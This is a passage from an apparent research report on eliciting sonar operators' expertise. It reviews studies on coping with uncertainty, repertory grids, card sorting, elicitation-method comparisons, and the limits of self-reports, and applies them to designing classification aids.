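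Their evidence came from 102 students, most of them male officers, at the Israel Defense Forces' staff college. Before a course on decision making began, each student wrote about a decision under uncertainty from his or her own military service. The instructions defined neither "decision" nor "uncertainty", which reduced the risk of suggesting an answer. The researchers then sorted the doubts into three types and the responses into five strategies:

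- **Reducing uncertainty:** looking for more information, asking for advice, or following an established rule.
- **Reasoning from assumptions:** filling a gap with a belief that fits the known facts, and dropping it if new evidence conflicts with it.
- **Weighing pros and cons:** comparing the possible gains and losses of competing options.
- **Suppressing uncertainty:** ignoring the doubt, relying on an unsupported hunch, or taking a gamble.
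- **Hedging:** preparing for a bad outcome or avoiding a step that cannot be reversed. Lipshitz and Strauss also call this "forestalling".

The table gives their counts for 122 pairs of a doubt and a response.

| Strategy | Missing information | Poor understanding | Evenly matched options | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reducing | 7 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Assumptions | 12 | 13 | 2 | 27 |
| Weighing | 4 | 4 | 15 | 23 |
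| Suppressing | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Hedging | 8 | 13 | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 | 122 |

The officers' responses varied with the type of doubt. They weighed pros and cons in almost half of the cases with evenly matched options, but seldom otherwise. When they did not understand the situation, they most often tried to reduce the uncertainty. When information was missing, they most often made assumptions (12 of 36 cases), though they also did so in 13 of the 54 cases of poor understanding. Lipshitz and Strauss advise caution because some of these numbers are very small.

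The researchers also propose that people first try to make sense of the situation, then look for information, then make assumptions if they can't find any. People weigh options if several seem good enough, and suppress their doubts as a last resort. This order remains a hypothesis. The counts provide no evidence about sequences because the researchers analysed only the first tactic an officer used against each doubt.

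Two people independently coded 40 of the cases and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for the type of doubt and 0.93 for the response (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The coders could therefore apply the categories consistently, but their agreement does not show that the officers remembered events accurately. Lipshitz and Strauss say that such reports cannot be taken as true records of past events or thoughts, and treat them as evidence of how people make sense of their experience. They nevertheless describe the officers' methods as adaptive, a stronger claim than the counts support, since matching a strategy to a type of doubt does not show that the decision turned out well.

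The categories also depend on a theory of good thinking. If an operator says "it just sounded like a trawler", a coder in an AEGIS study might classify the remark as expert pattern recognition. Under Lipshitz and Strauss's scheme, a coder who saw too little justification for the same remark could classify it as suppression. Neither classification can establish whether the operator could tell trawlers from other vessels by ear.

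### The strategies in sonar, and what they mean for an aid

The contact with lines at 10 and 30 hertz can illustrate all five strategies. Suppose the operator's database contains a trawler with the six-cylinder engine and a small cargo ship with the three-cylinder one. Telling them apart matters because the trawler may be towing a net.

The operator could reduce the uncertainty by listening longer for the missing line at 5 hertz or asking the supervisor for a second opinion. An aid could help by showing that this line would separate the two candidates and by searching for it in the accumulated sound. A confidence score alone does not show the operator what to look for. Klein lists limited opportunities to seek information among the ways technology can interfere with expertise.

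Six of the 30 cases in the table's row for reducing uncertainty involved following a rule. But an operator who follows a local rule to treat every such engine as a four-stroke removes the doubt without learning anything about the contact. Designers who hear a rule like this in an interview should ask where it came from before they put it into software.

If the line at 5 hertz never appears, the operator may assume a four-stroke engine because trawlers are common in the area. The operator would then provisionally call the contact a trawler and reconsider if its movements did not fit. A system that displays only "trawler" may hide the assumption about the engine. Others in the control room could take the label as a finding about the engine, when it partly reflects local traffic. A better display would show "trawler, assuming a four-stroke engine" and warn the operator when new evidence conflicted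 with that assumption.

Morrison and colleagues built something similar for air defence. One part of their display lists the evidence for and against an assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions a commander must accept to agree with it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the commander may have to assume it is armed. Seeing that assumption listed could prompt the commander to send a friendly aircraft to look. A submarine crew has fewer ways to check, but could at least see which further sounds would count against the label.

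An operator who thinks both vessels equally likely might instead weigh the evidence for each. In 25 cases of weighing that Lipshitz and Strauss examined more closely, officers chose one of the original options 20 times and developed a new one five times. In 15 of the 20, the chosen option had more advantages or fewer disadvantages than its rival. If sonar operators also tend to count points on each side, a long list of evidence could mislead them, because several harmonics from one engine may look like independent clues. An aid should group these harmonics before it sets the trawler and the cargo ship side by side.

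The operator might also report "cargo ship" and not mention the trawler. This is suppression, and a single-label display makes it easy because it doesn't keep the alternative. Suppression was the least common strategy in the officers' reports, but Lipshitz and Strauss suspect that people were reluctant to admit to it. It could therefore be common among sonar operators even if few mention it in interviews. Keeping the rejected candidates in the contact's record would at least let the next operator see that there had been some doubt.

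Finally, the crew could hedge by staying well clear of any possible net while the operator keeps listening. Ranking candidates by probability is not enough for this, because a one-in-ten chance that the contact is a trawler could matter more to the captain than a nine-in-ten chance that it is a cargo ship. The aid should therefore keep dangerous candidates visible in both the control room and the sound room, and show which planned courses would be safe whichever vessel it is.

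Fighter pilots' assumptions depended on what they were uncertain about, according to research by Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre that Lipshitz and Strauss quote. When sensors confirmed a threat but could not classify it, pilots assumed the worst, because an unfamiliar signal might come from a new and more dangerous weapon. When sensors could not confirm that a threat existed, pilots tended to assume the best, because evasive action could expose them to other known threats. A classifier that always picks the nearest known type would not warn a crew that a signal is unfamiliar, so sonar software should be able to report that a contact is clearly present but matches nothing in its database.

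None of the 102 officers' cases showed use of numerical probabilities, and Klein reports that experienced people do not seem to quantify uncertainty. These findings are a reason to test whether sonar operators can use a confidence score, but weak evidence that they cannot. People may leave numbers out of their accounts because nobody gave them any at the time.

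## Comparison tasks using recordings and displays

In a comparison task, the researcher gives the expert recordings, displays or cards to group or rate, then studies the result. An operator who has just heard two recordings can say how they differ without recalling a past voyage. Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, call such tasks "contrived", to distinguish them from interviews and from analysis of the expert's usual work. They argue that a contrived task can reveal how an expert reasons even when the researcher doesn't ask about it. If so, these tasks could help researchers study the quick recognitions that CDM interviews capture poorly.

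### The repertory grid

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955 as part of a theory of personality. Kelly thought that people make sense of things through contrasts, and that a word's meaning depends on what the person contrasts it with. One operator may use "smooth" as the opposite of "rough", while another uses "quiet". The researcher therefore records both ends of every contrast in the operator's own words.

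With sonar recordings, the interview has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses a set of recordings.
2. The researcher plays three of them and asks which two are alike, in what way, and how the third differs. The answer supplies one contrast.
3. The researcher repeats this with other sets of three until the operator has no new contrasts to offer. Ten recordings make 120 possible sets, but seven to ten sets are usually enough.
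4. The operator rates every recording on every contrast, for example from 1 to 5.

In the last step, the operator uses each contrast to rate recordings that did not prompt it, so the ratings can contain patterns the operator never put into words.

### A worked grid

In this invented example, an operator has classed recordings A, B and C as merchant ships and D as a fishing vessel. The operator says that A and C are deep while B is high-pitched, that A and B have a steady beat while D's wanders, and that C and D rattle while B is smooth. The operator then rates all four recordings.

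| Contrast (1 to 5) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady beat to wandering beat | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Deep to high-pitched | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Smooth to rattling | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A simple measure of the distance between two recordings is the sum of the differences between their ratings. For A and B, the differences are 1, 2 and 0, so the distance is 3.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
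| **A** | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| **B** | | 7 | 7 |
| **C** | | | 2 |

C and D are the closest pair, although the operator gave them different labels. C is much farther from A and B, the other two "merchant ships". The operator seems to hear a distinction among merchant ships that the label leaves out, and the researcher can now ask what C and D have in common. Both may have worn machinery, or C may be a fishing vessel, but the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

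The result also depends on which contrasts the researcher counts. The recordings with a wandering beat are also the ones that rattle, so the operator may have described a single impression twice. Without the rattling row, C is as close to A as B is, at 3 points. C and D are still the closest pair, but the recordings no longer divide neatly into two groups. A designer who treated the two rows as independent clues would make the same mistake as an operator who counts several harmonics of one engine as separate clues.

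### Sonar experts and sound engineers

McCabe and Baber (2021) used the grid to compare sonar experts with experienced sound engineers. Participants described features they could hear or see in hydrophone recordings. The researchers used the contrasts participants drew to try to work out each group's "frame", the background understanding that guides what a person notices and how they interpret it.

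Sound engineers are a good comparison group for sonar experts because they have trained ears but no particular reason to know about ships. If both groups can tell a regular thump from an irregular one, they are probably using general listening skill. If only the sonar experts connect the thump with the number of propeller blades, they are probably drawing on knowledge of vessels. An explanation aid such as McCabe's VINAS could use both kinds of distinction, but a new operator would need more help with those that depend on knowledge of vessels.

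A difference between groups shows that background affects what people report hearing, but researchers need recordings with known sources to test whether the additional contrasts experts report help them identify vessels.

### Card sorting

In a card sort, the expert puts cards into piles of similar items and usually explains the piles. This is quicker than a grid because the expert has no scales to fill in, but it records less about each pair of cards, only whether they are in the same pile.

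Shobe and Fiore, in *Similarity and Priority of the Submarine Officer of the Deck*, gave submarine officers 20 cards, each naming a type of information available to the officer controlling the boat, such as sonar detection displays or the boat's own course and speed. The participants were 40 qualified officers, 50 students and four senior officers who served as the experts. The students sorted the cards before and after a 12-week course. The researchers noted whether each person had put each pair of cards together, then correlated one person's answers with another's, so a correlation of 1 would mean identical sorts.

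| Group | Average correlation within the group | Average correlation with the experts' combined sort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students before the course | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Students after the course | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qualified officers | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Agreement with the experts rose with training and experience, but the students may simply have learned the headings the course used to present the material. Even qualified officers agreed with one another only modestly, so a display organised around one officer's piles might confuse another officer.

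These cards carried descriptions. For classification, the researcher must choose between names and actual sounds. Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues, in *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, compared sorts of items, cards and labels on a computer, and found no significant differences in the types of knowledge people expressed. However, the subject was fruit, which people can easily describe from memory. Recordings seem the better choice for sonar, because a card marked "trawler" will prompt whatever an operator believes about trawlers, which may not match how a particular trawler sounds.

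### Limited information and hard cases

Hoffman's study of aerial photograph interpreters, done in preparation for an expert system, included two other tasks. In the limited information task, the expert interpreted photographs without the usual background information. In the "tough cases" method, the expert worked on material that was difficult even for a specialist.

A sonar version of the limited information task could test the effect of expectations directly. One group of operators would hear an ambiguous recording with no briefing, and another would hear the same recording after a warning about trawlers. If the second group said "trawler" more often, the briefing would have contributed to the classification, even if the operators attributed it to propeller beats. This is better evidence than an answer to the hypothetical question in a CDM interview, where an operator has to imagine not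 having heard a briefing. However, operators at sea normally have some background information, so their performance without it may be a poor measure of how well they do the job.

In a related task, "twenty questions", the expert must ask for each piece of information and the researcher infers rules from the requests. An operator who always asks for the shaft rate before the location probably gives the shaft rate some priority. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tried this with a specialist in lighting for industrial inspection. The task produced about as many rules as a structured interview, but a smaller share of them could go into the finished expert system.

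Difficult recordings, like non-routine incidents in an interview, are useful because the expert has to work at them. Researchers can also give the same recording to several experts. But a set made up entirely of difficult recordings could produce contrasts that matter only for rare contacts, so a researcher should probably include some ordinary ones.

### Which method produces more

Researchers at Nottingham University and their partners ran a series of experiments on elicitation methods in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews the designs. Most of the tasks involved identification, classification or diagnosis, so the experiments are more relevant to sonar than studies of planning or design would be.

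In the main design, each participant used one "natural" method (an interview or thinking aloud while solving a problem), then one contrived method (a card sort or laddering, in which the expert arranges concepts in a hierarchy). The researchers translated everything into if-then rules, counted the conditions in them, and divided the total by the minutes spent on the session and the translation.

Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, applied this design to flint tools and pottery, with eight experts in each field. Thinking aloud was the least efficient method. Across the series, the contrived methods did well, and the knowledge they produced tended to complement what the natural methods produced. Shadbolt and colleagues add that thinking aloud captured some knowledge that was hard to get in other ways, so low efficiency alone is not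 enough reason to drop it.

Counting conditions per minute favours methods whose output is already structured, because piles of cards take less time to translate than a transcript. The time saved matters to a design team, but the count gives a trivial condition the same weight as one that prevents a collision, and it does not measure whether the rules are correct. In the lighting study, the card sort produced fewer rules than the interview, but Schweickert and colleagues found no evident difference in the proportion the expert later approved.

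Two other results suggest that interviewing a single operator could miss much of the relevant knowledge. Shadbolt and colleagues report an experiment with 32 geology students in which the knowledge elicited from all the students together covered the subject well, but each individual's covered only about 30% of it. The students who thought aloud made very few wrong identifications, so the gaps were probably not mainly due to ignorance. They could identify rocks without revealing much of how they did it. Experienced experts might reveal more, but nobody could check this in the same way because there was no complete body of expert knowledge to compare theirs with.

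Burton and colleagues also ran elicitation sessions with people who knew nothing about the subject, who built plausible sets of rules from common sense. Someone who has never been to sea could guess that a large ship sounds deeper than a small one. A sensible-looking grid from a sonar operator is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Researchers should give the same recordings to novices and pay most attention to what the operators add to the novices' answers.

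### What the chosen material leaves out

A comparison task can reveal only the distinctions that matter for the material the researcher supplies. If all four recordings are of diesel vessels, operators will not use them to explain how a steam turbine sounds. Adding recordings of other vessels would fix this, but some expert knowledge depends on information that no recording contains.

Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of buildings downtown. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. The forecaster could state this rule in conversation, but it would probably never have come up in a session spent sorting satellite images, because it depended on looking out the window at the buildings.

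The Norwegian study *Human Expertise as Technology* (Christiansen, 2025) gives more examples, from three experienced chief engineers who discussed faults they had noticed when the ship's monitoring system had raised no alarm. They had heard a faulty gearbox bearing and a missing tooth in a thruster gear. One felt the ship moving wrongly as it approached port and telephoned the bridge. The speed regulator had stuck at full throttle. Another could tell from the force needed to open the engine room door that something was wrong with the ventilation. The engineers also smelled small fuel leaks, which the monitoring system almost never detected.

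Taking people out of the engine room would remove this information unless designers added sensors to replace it. A fixed sensor also cannot walk towards a strange noise, as an engineer can, or ask a colleague to come and listen. Christiansen suggests that some of the skill could be automated, and proposes a formula for the value of a detection by sound:

V = Q × ΔS/Δt

Here Q is the observer's relative experience, S is the spectrum of the sound, and ΔS/Δt is how quickly the spectrum changes. The sounds being compared have to be recorded under similar engine loads, because even a healthy engine sounds different at different speeds. The formula is a hypothesis drawn from the engineers' discussion. Christiansen had no measurements of Q and later described it as covering many factors, including the observer's physical condition.

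The study is also a group interview about remembered cases, so it is subject to errors of memory. All three engineers had become lecturers, which may have made them unusually good at explaining their work. They described faults they had caught, and one engine that broke down after the chief heard a bad valve and decided not to intervene. The study has no count of suspicious noises that turned out to be harmless, so it cannot show how reliable the engineers' senses were.

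Recordings leave out less of a sonar operator's work than of an engineer's, because operators already rely on hydrophones and displays. But an operator at sea can change the settings, listen for longer and recognise the noise of their own vessel. Recordings may also be too short. In the invented interview about a fishing vessel, the decisive change in propeller rate took about 20 minutes, so a 30-second clip would not have shown it.

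### From a word to a rule

Even if a grid shows that operators consistently separate "metallic" sounds from "dull" ones, a programmer still doesn't know what to measure. These words describe perceptions, and operators may have no access to the process that produces those perceptions.

In *Collaboratively Identifying and Referring to Sounds with Words and Phrases*, Brock, Gaumond and colleagues (2014) review an early attempt to relate listeners' descriptions of sounds to acoustic measurements. In the 1950s, L. N. Solomon asked experienced sonar listeners to rate training sounds on a large set of seven-point scales. Seven interpretable dimensions together accounted for 40.5% of the variation in the ratings. Solomon then correlated the sounds' rank on each dimension with their loudness in eight frequency bands, and only about one in five of the correlations was statistically significant. "Heavy"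 sounds had most of their energy at low frequencies, but four other dimensions, including "clarity", had almost no significant correlations with the measurements. The listeners may have been responding to rhythm or to changes over time, which Solomon did not measure.

Even the rating scale can misrepresent what listeners hear. In another experiment that Brock and colleagues describe, eleven people with no sonar experience judged how similar pairs of echoes were. After the researchers removed three people whose judgements were very different, the echoes from targets formed a clear group, although nobody had told the listeners what a target was. This is good evidence that similarity ratings can reveal a distinction without anyone naming it. The listeners used words such as "ping" and "swoosh", but the researchers found no smooth gradation from one to the other. A five-point scale from ping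 to swoosh would have forced the listeners to report degrees of difference that they perhaps did not hear.

Researchers can study what makes people apply a word to a sound by altering the sound and seeing when they stop using the word. Brock and colleagues cite work by Aramaki and others, who made synthetic sounds of glass, metal and wooden objects being struck, with gradual transitions between the materials. Listeners assigned each sound to a material. A model of their choices needed two acoustic measures for metal, three for wood and five for glass. How quickly the sound died away was the most important measure for metal and wood, while no single measure dominated for glass. So a one-word answer may depend on several properties that the listener never mentions.

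The same approach would work for the invented grid. An engineer could edit recording D to make its beat steady, leave the rattle unchanged, and play it to the operator again. If the operator still rated it close to C, that rating would probably depend mostly on the rattle. The grid helps the engineer choose which of the many measurable properties to alter.

### Checking the ratings across people

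Comparison tasks can address some of these objections because ten operators can use a grid to rate the same recordings on the same contrasts, whereas CDM interviewees usually describe different incidents. If the operators all rate C as rattling, they share a meaning for the word. If their ratings vary widely, the designer should not use "rattling" in an explanation without an example of the sound. Repeating the task a month later would show whether each operator's ratings are stable.

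Brock and colleagues tested shared meaning more directly. They recruited ten pairs of people with no experience of sonar echoes and seated the partners on opposite sides of a partition. Both partners had the same eight echoes, but in different orders. One described the sounds, and the other tried to put them in the same order. They could use any words but could not imitate a sound. Each pair did this six times, with a new set of eight echoes halfway through.

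The listeners placed 70% of the echoes exactly right and chose at least the right class, such as an oil rig or a simulated target, for 91%. Each set contained four classes, with four, two, one and one echoes, so a pair who could communicate only the class and guessed the rest would still get half the positions right on average. Words therefore conveyed the class very well, but differences within a class only moderately well.

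Partners also had to work to agree on descriptions. In one exchange, a listener compared some echoes to a match being struck, and the partner did not recognise the description until they had discussed which group of sounds it meant. That pair used 1,202 words in their first trial and 288 in their third. Sonar operators who trained together have presumably agreed on many of their terms already, so they would need few words to describe sounds to each other, though an outsider might not understand them. A design team could run the same test with operators, using the contrasts from a grid, to find out which terms different crews understand.

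Operators who describe sounds in the same terms can still misclassify them in the same way. Those from one school may all hear a wandering beat and take it for a trawler, and their ratings would agree perfectly even if half of those contacts were merchant ships changing speed. If researchers choose recordings of vessels whose identity they know, they can later score the operators' classifications and check whether the ratings on each contrast separate one type of vessel from another.

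## Experiments on memory, self-explanation and omission

When a sonar operator says they recognized a trawler by its uneven propeller beat, the interviewer usually has no independent record of what the operator was thinking. Experimenters can influence a person's choice, confirm the influence by comparing groups, and then ask the person why they chose as they did. They can also record what people say while working on a problem and compare it with what they say afterwards. Most participants in these experiments were students doing simple tasks, and none were sonar operators, but the experiments are still the most direct tests of whether what people did can be inferred from what they say.

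### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly about position, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

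In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent, students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the memorised words doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. About a third accepted the connection once the researchers suggested it, but this was not good evidence of insight. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as had probably been influenced.

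Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone in this group said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

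Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such results that people explain their choices by applying general beliefs about causes. Their explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A propeller beat is both, so an operator could correctly name it as the reason for a classification without having observed their own thinking. The operator is less likely to mention influences that seem irrelevant to a ship's identity, such as the label they gave the previous contact or where a trace appeared on the screen.

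The experiments can't supply an error rate for operators' explanations, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the choices had no serious consequences. However, the researchers were no better at predicting which influences would matter than the participants were at reporting them. A designer who doubts an operator's explanation should be slow to replace it with one that sounds more sensible.

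### Current thoughts and later explanations

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, and can often still report it immediately afterwards. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

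On this view, many of the questions that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked for information that people could not have had in memory. Some asked people why they had behaved differently from another group, a comparison they had never made. Others asked how they would have acted in different circumstances. Often people could give a reasonable answer without consulting their memory, and in most of the studies enough time had passed for the relevant thoughts to have left short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that, in Maier's results, those who described the solution as arriving in a single step did not report the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did.

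Their argument implies that some of the CDM's probes are better than others. "What did you want to know that you couldn't see?" asks about something an operator may have thought at the time. "What would you have called it if nobody had mentioned merchant ships?" can only produce an inference, because the operator never experienced that situation. The answer may still help show what an operator believes about briefings, but an analyst should not record it as part of what happened.

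Ericsson and Simon preferred to have people think aloud, saying whatever was on their minds as they worked, without explaining it. They cited a card-sorting experiment in which people stated their rule on each trial before placing the card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. The experiment shows that words and actions can agree almost perfectly when little time separates them, although a rule about cards is much easier to state than an impression of a sound.

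Thinking aloud works less well for skills that people have practised for years. With repetition, the intermediate steps of a task stop passing through short-term memory, so people cannot report them. In one memory experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, ten extra practice trials reduced how often people reported the linking words they had used. Chess grandmasters, too, often do not mention the information that leads them straight to a move. Wilson and Dunn's later review, *Self-Knowledge*, includes perception among the processes that people cannot observe in themselves. An experienced operator who thinks aloud will probably say more about the 30 to 45 seconds of checking than about the first impression.

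Thinking aloud can also change how well people perform. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem: adding three-digit numbers in their heads, solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing visual patterns. Compared with working silently, thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. It made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks, but it slowed the students by 44% on anagrams.

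Ericsson and Simon's theory did not predict this pattern. It implied that thinking aloud would not affect performance on the gambles but might affect it on the visual patterns, which people must translate into words. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare people who think aloud with people who work silently on each new task. This comparison seems essential for sonar, because an operator's own voice could mask a faint sound. Asking operators to speak only during pauses in a recording might help, though it would delay their accounts slightly.

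### Skill without a stated rule

An operator might also classify well without knowing any rule that explains the success. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested this possibility with simple computer simulations. In one of them, people managed a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to hire. The factory followed this formula:

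P(now) = 2 × W − P(before)

Here P is output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds, each limited to between 1 and 12. If the factory made 5,000 tons last time and the manager hires 800 workers, it makes 11,000 tons this time, because 2 × 8 − 5 = 11. On about two-thirds of trials, the computer also moved the output up or down by 1,000 tons. The aim was to keep production at 9,000 tons.

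Practice made people better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk while they worked. People who controlled the simulated factory well tended to give worse answers than those who controlled it badly. If the same were true of sonar, the more skilled operators would tend to give interviewers less accurate answers about how the task works.

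Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a less alarming explanation. A good manager reaches 9,000 tons early and stays nearby, and so sees only a small part of how the factory behaves. Suppose managers have to say on the questionnaire what happens when output is 3,000 tons and they hire 500 workers. The answer is 7,000 tons, but a good manager may never have been in that position. A bad manager has probably been in many more positions, including that one.

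Buchner and colleagues first tested this idea on 38 students, who each ran the factory for 60 trials and then answered 12 questions. Across two experiments they found the pattern they had predicted, but only under certain conditions. Students who were on target more often had seen fewer different situations, and those who had seen more situations answered more questions correctly. Dianne Berry, one of the original researchers, co-wrote this reinterpretation. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, also found little evidence for a strong split between skill at the task and knowledge people can state.

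So the sugar factory experiment is weak evidence that expert operators have skills they cannot describe at all, and better evidence for asking them about contacts they often handle. An operator who has spent years in a busy shipping lane may classify merchant ships quickly but have little to say about a general theory of ship noise. A questionnaire about the theory would underestimate what that operator knows.

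### What careful questioning can recover

Some people do not even remember which option they chose. In an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) reported in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, 80 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed only about 27% of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. In a later thesis on this effect, Vogel found that people missed false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it.

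In an earlier experiment with 120 people, the same team found no significant differences in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations for real choices and those for swapped ones. The confidence and detail of an operator's account of one contact are therefore not much evidence that it is true. The details may still show what the operator knows about ships in general.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and added a long interview after one of the three swapped choices. The chosen card lay face down while the interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of seeing the two photographs and describe what happened, step by step. The interviewer used questions such as "What happens after this?" and never asked why. After the other swaps, the experimenter handed over the card and asked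 for a reason, as in the original experiment.

| When the student noticed the swap | After a long interview | After a brief question |
|---|---:|---:|
| On seeing the card again | 8 | 5 |
| Later, identifying the picture at once | 9 | 4 |
| Later, with more doubt or prompting | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 25 | 48 |

Students noticed 80% of the swaps after a long interview and 33% after a brief question, but the interviewer knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this did not matter, because the transcripts confirm that the interviewer's questions never mentioned the faces. However, the interviews lasted from 17 to 45 minutes, and anyone who spends that long thinking about a face will probably recognise it better afterwards. The transcripts can't rule out this explanation for the difference.

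The 80% also doesn't measure how accurately the students explained their choices. Noticing a swap requires remembering which face was chosen, but a student could remember that and still be wrong about what made the face attractive, and the experimenters had no way to check. The interviews also began seconds after a choice that had taken about three seconds, whereas CDM interviews typically take place weeks or months later.

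The style of questioning is still worth copying, because it suggests fewer answers to the interviewee. Hoffman's form for a short case interview includes the question "How did you use your knowledge of typical patterns?" An operator who used no such knowledge would have to contradict the interviewer to say so, which is not a problem with "What did you do next?" The long interviews also produced about 2,900 words each, compared with 208 for the brief ones, and more of those words described what the students had done. A sequence of actions is probably more useful to a designer than a list of reasons, because a sonar log can confirm at least some of the actions.

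### Forgetting and invention within minutes

Russo and colleagues also measured what people lose between doing a task and describing it. The students thought aloud on some problems. On others, they worked silently and reported their thoughts immediately after each one. While reporting, some students saw only their answer and others saw the original problem. In a further condition, all of them saw the problem with a replay of their own eye movements. The table gives the average number of statements per problem.

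| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, with the answer | Afterwards, with the problem | Afterwards, with eye movements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Anagrams | 13.2 | about 5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Visual patterns | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

Students made 25% to 74% fewer statements when they had only the answer in front of them than when they thought aloud. In the addition task, they made 82% fewer statements about early steps but only 30% fewer about final steps. An operator may similarly remember deciding that a contact was a trawler and forget most of the listening that led to the decision.

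Seeing the original problem again brought back more statements, but some were probably inventions. For addition, students reported more steps afterwards than they had while thinking aloud. (The paper's text calls this a decrease, but the figures show an increase.) Students who can see the numbers can work out how they must have added them. Russo and colleagues warned that such reconstruction is most likely in tasks with a known procedure. Identifying an engine from its harmonics is such a task. An operator who sees the lines again can calculate the base frequency and sincerely report having done so at the time, even if the original label was a guess.

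These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the think-aloud reports, because no perfect record of the students' thoughts exists. Some of the apparent forgetting could be a change caused by talking itself. But *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports a similar pattern. People who spoke while deciding said more in total and revealed more of the steps between seeing the options and choosing, while those who spoke afterwards said more about the final choice.

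An operator may remember an emergency vividly without remembering the cues well. A dangerous or unusual contact is probably easier to remember than one anagram among 45, but the students forgot the steps of their solution even though they knew which problem they had just solved.

Replaying a recording is an obvious remedy, and researchers have used helmet-camera footage this way with firefighters. The eye-movement replay was a laboratory version, and it brought the number of statements back to roughly the level of thinking aloud. But Russo and colleagues also told the students in this condition to explain why they had looked where they did, which encourages people to make up reasons. The increase could therefore reflect better memory, invented reasons, or both.

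For sonar, a replay should include the sound, the display and the operator's settings. It could correct mistakes about the order of events and show whether a cue was present. If the propeller beat became audible only after the operator had entered "trawler", it did not prompt the label. But if the beat came first, the recording cannot show that the operator noticed it. To limit reconstruction, the interviewer should record the operator's account before the replay and keep it separate from the account given afterwards.

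### Learning later what the contact was

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how much they had expected it. In a 1970s experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

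People can forget that they have changed their minds even when no outcome is involved. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay shifted towards the position they had defended. When the experimenters asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as if they had always held it. Students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

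Both effects matter in the invented example of a contact that an operator first called a merchant ship and then a fishing vessel. If the crew later learns from a harbour record that it was a trawler, the operator's account might change as follows.

| At the time | After the identity is known |
|---|---|
| "Merchant, fairly sure" at 02:14 | "I put merchant, but I wasn't happy with it" |
| A steady propeller beat, which fits a merchant ship | No mention of the steady beat |
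| A varying rate at 02:31, with no clear meaning | "The revs gave it away" |
| A possible winch at 02:41 | "Then we heard the winch, which confirmed it" |

An operator could say all of this honestly. If the harbour record had instead shown a merchant ship slowing to collect a pilot, the varying rate would have fit that explanation equally well, and the operator might have attributed the winch noise to their own vessel.

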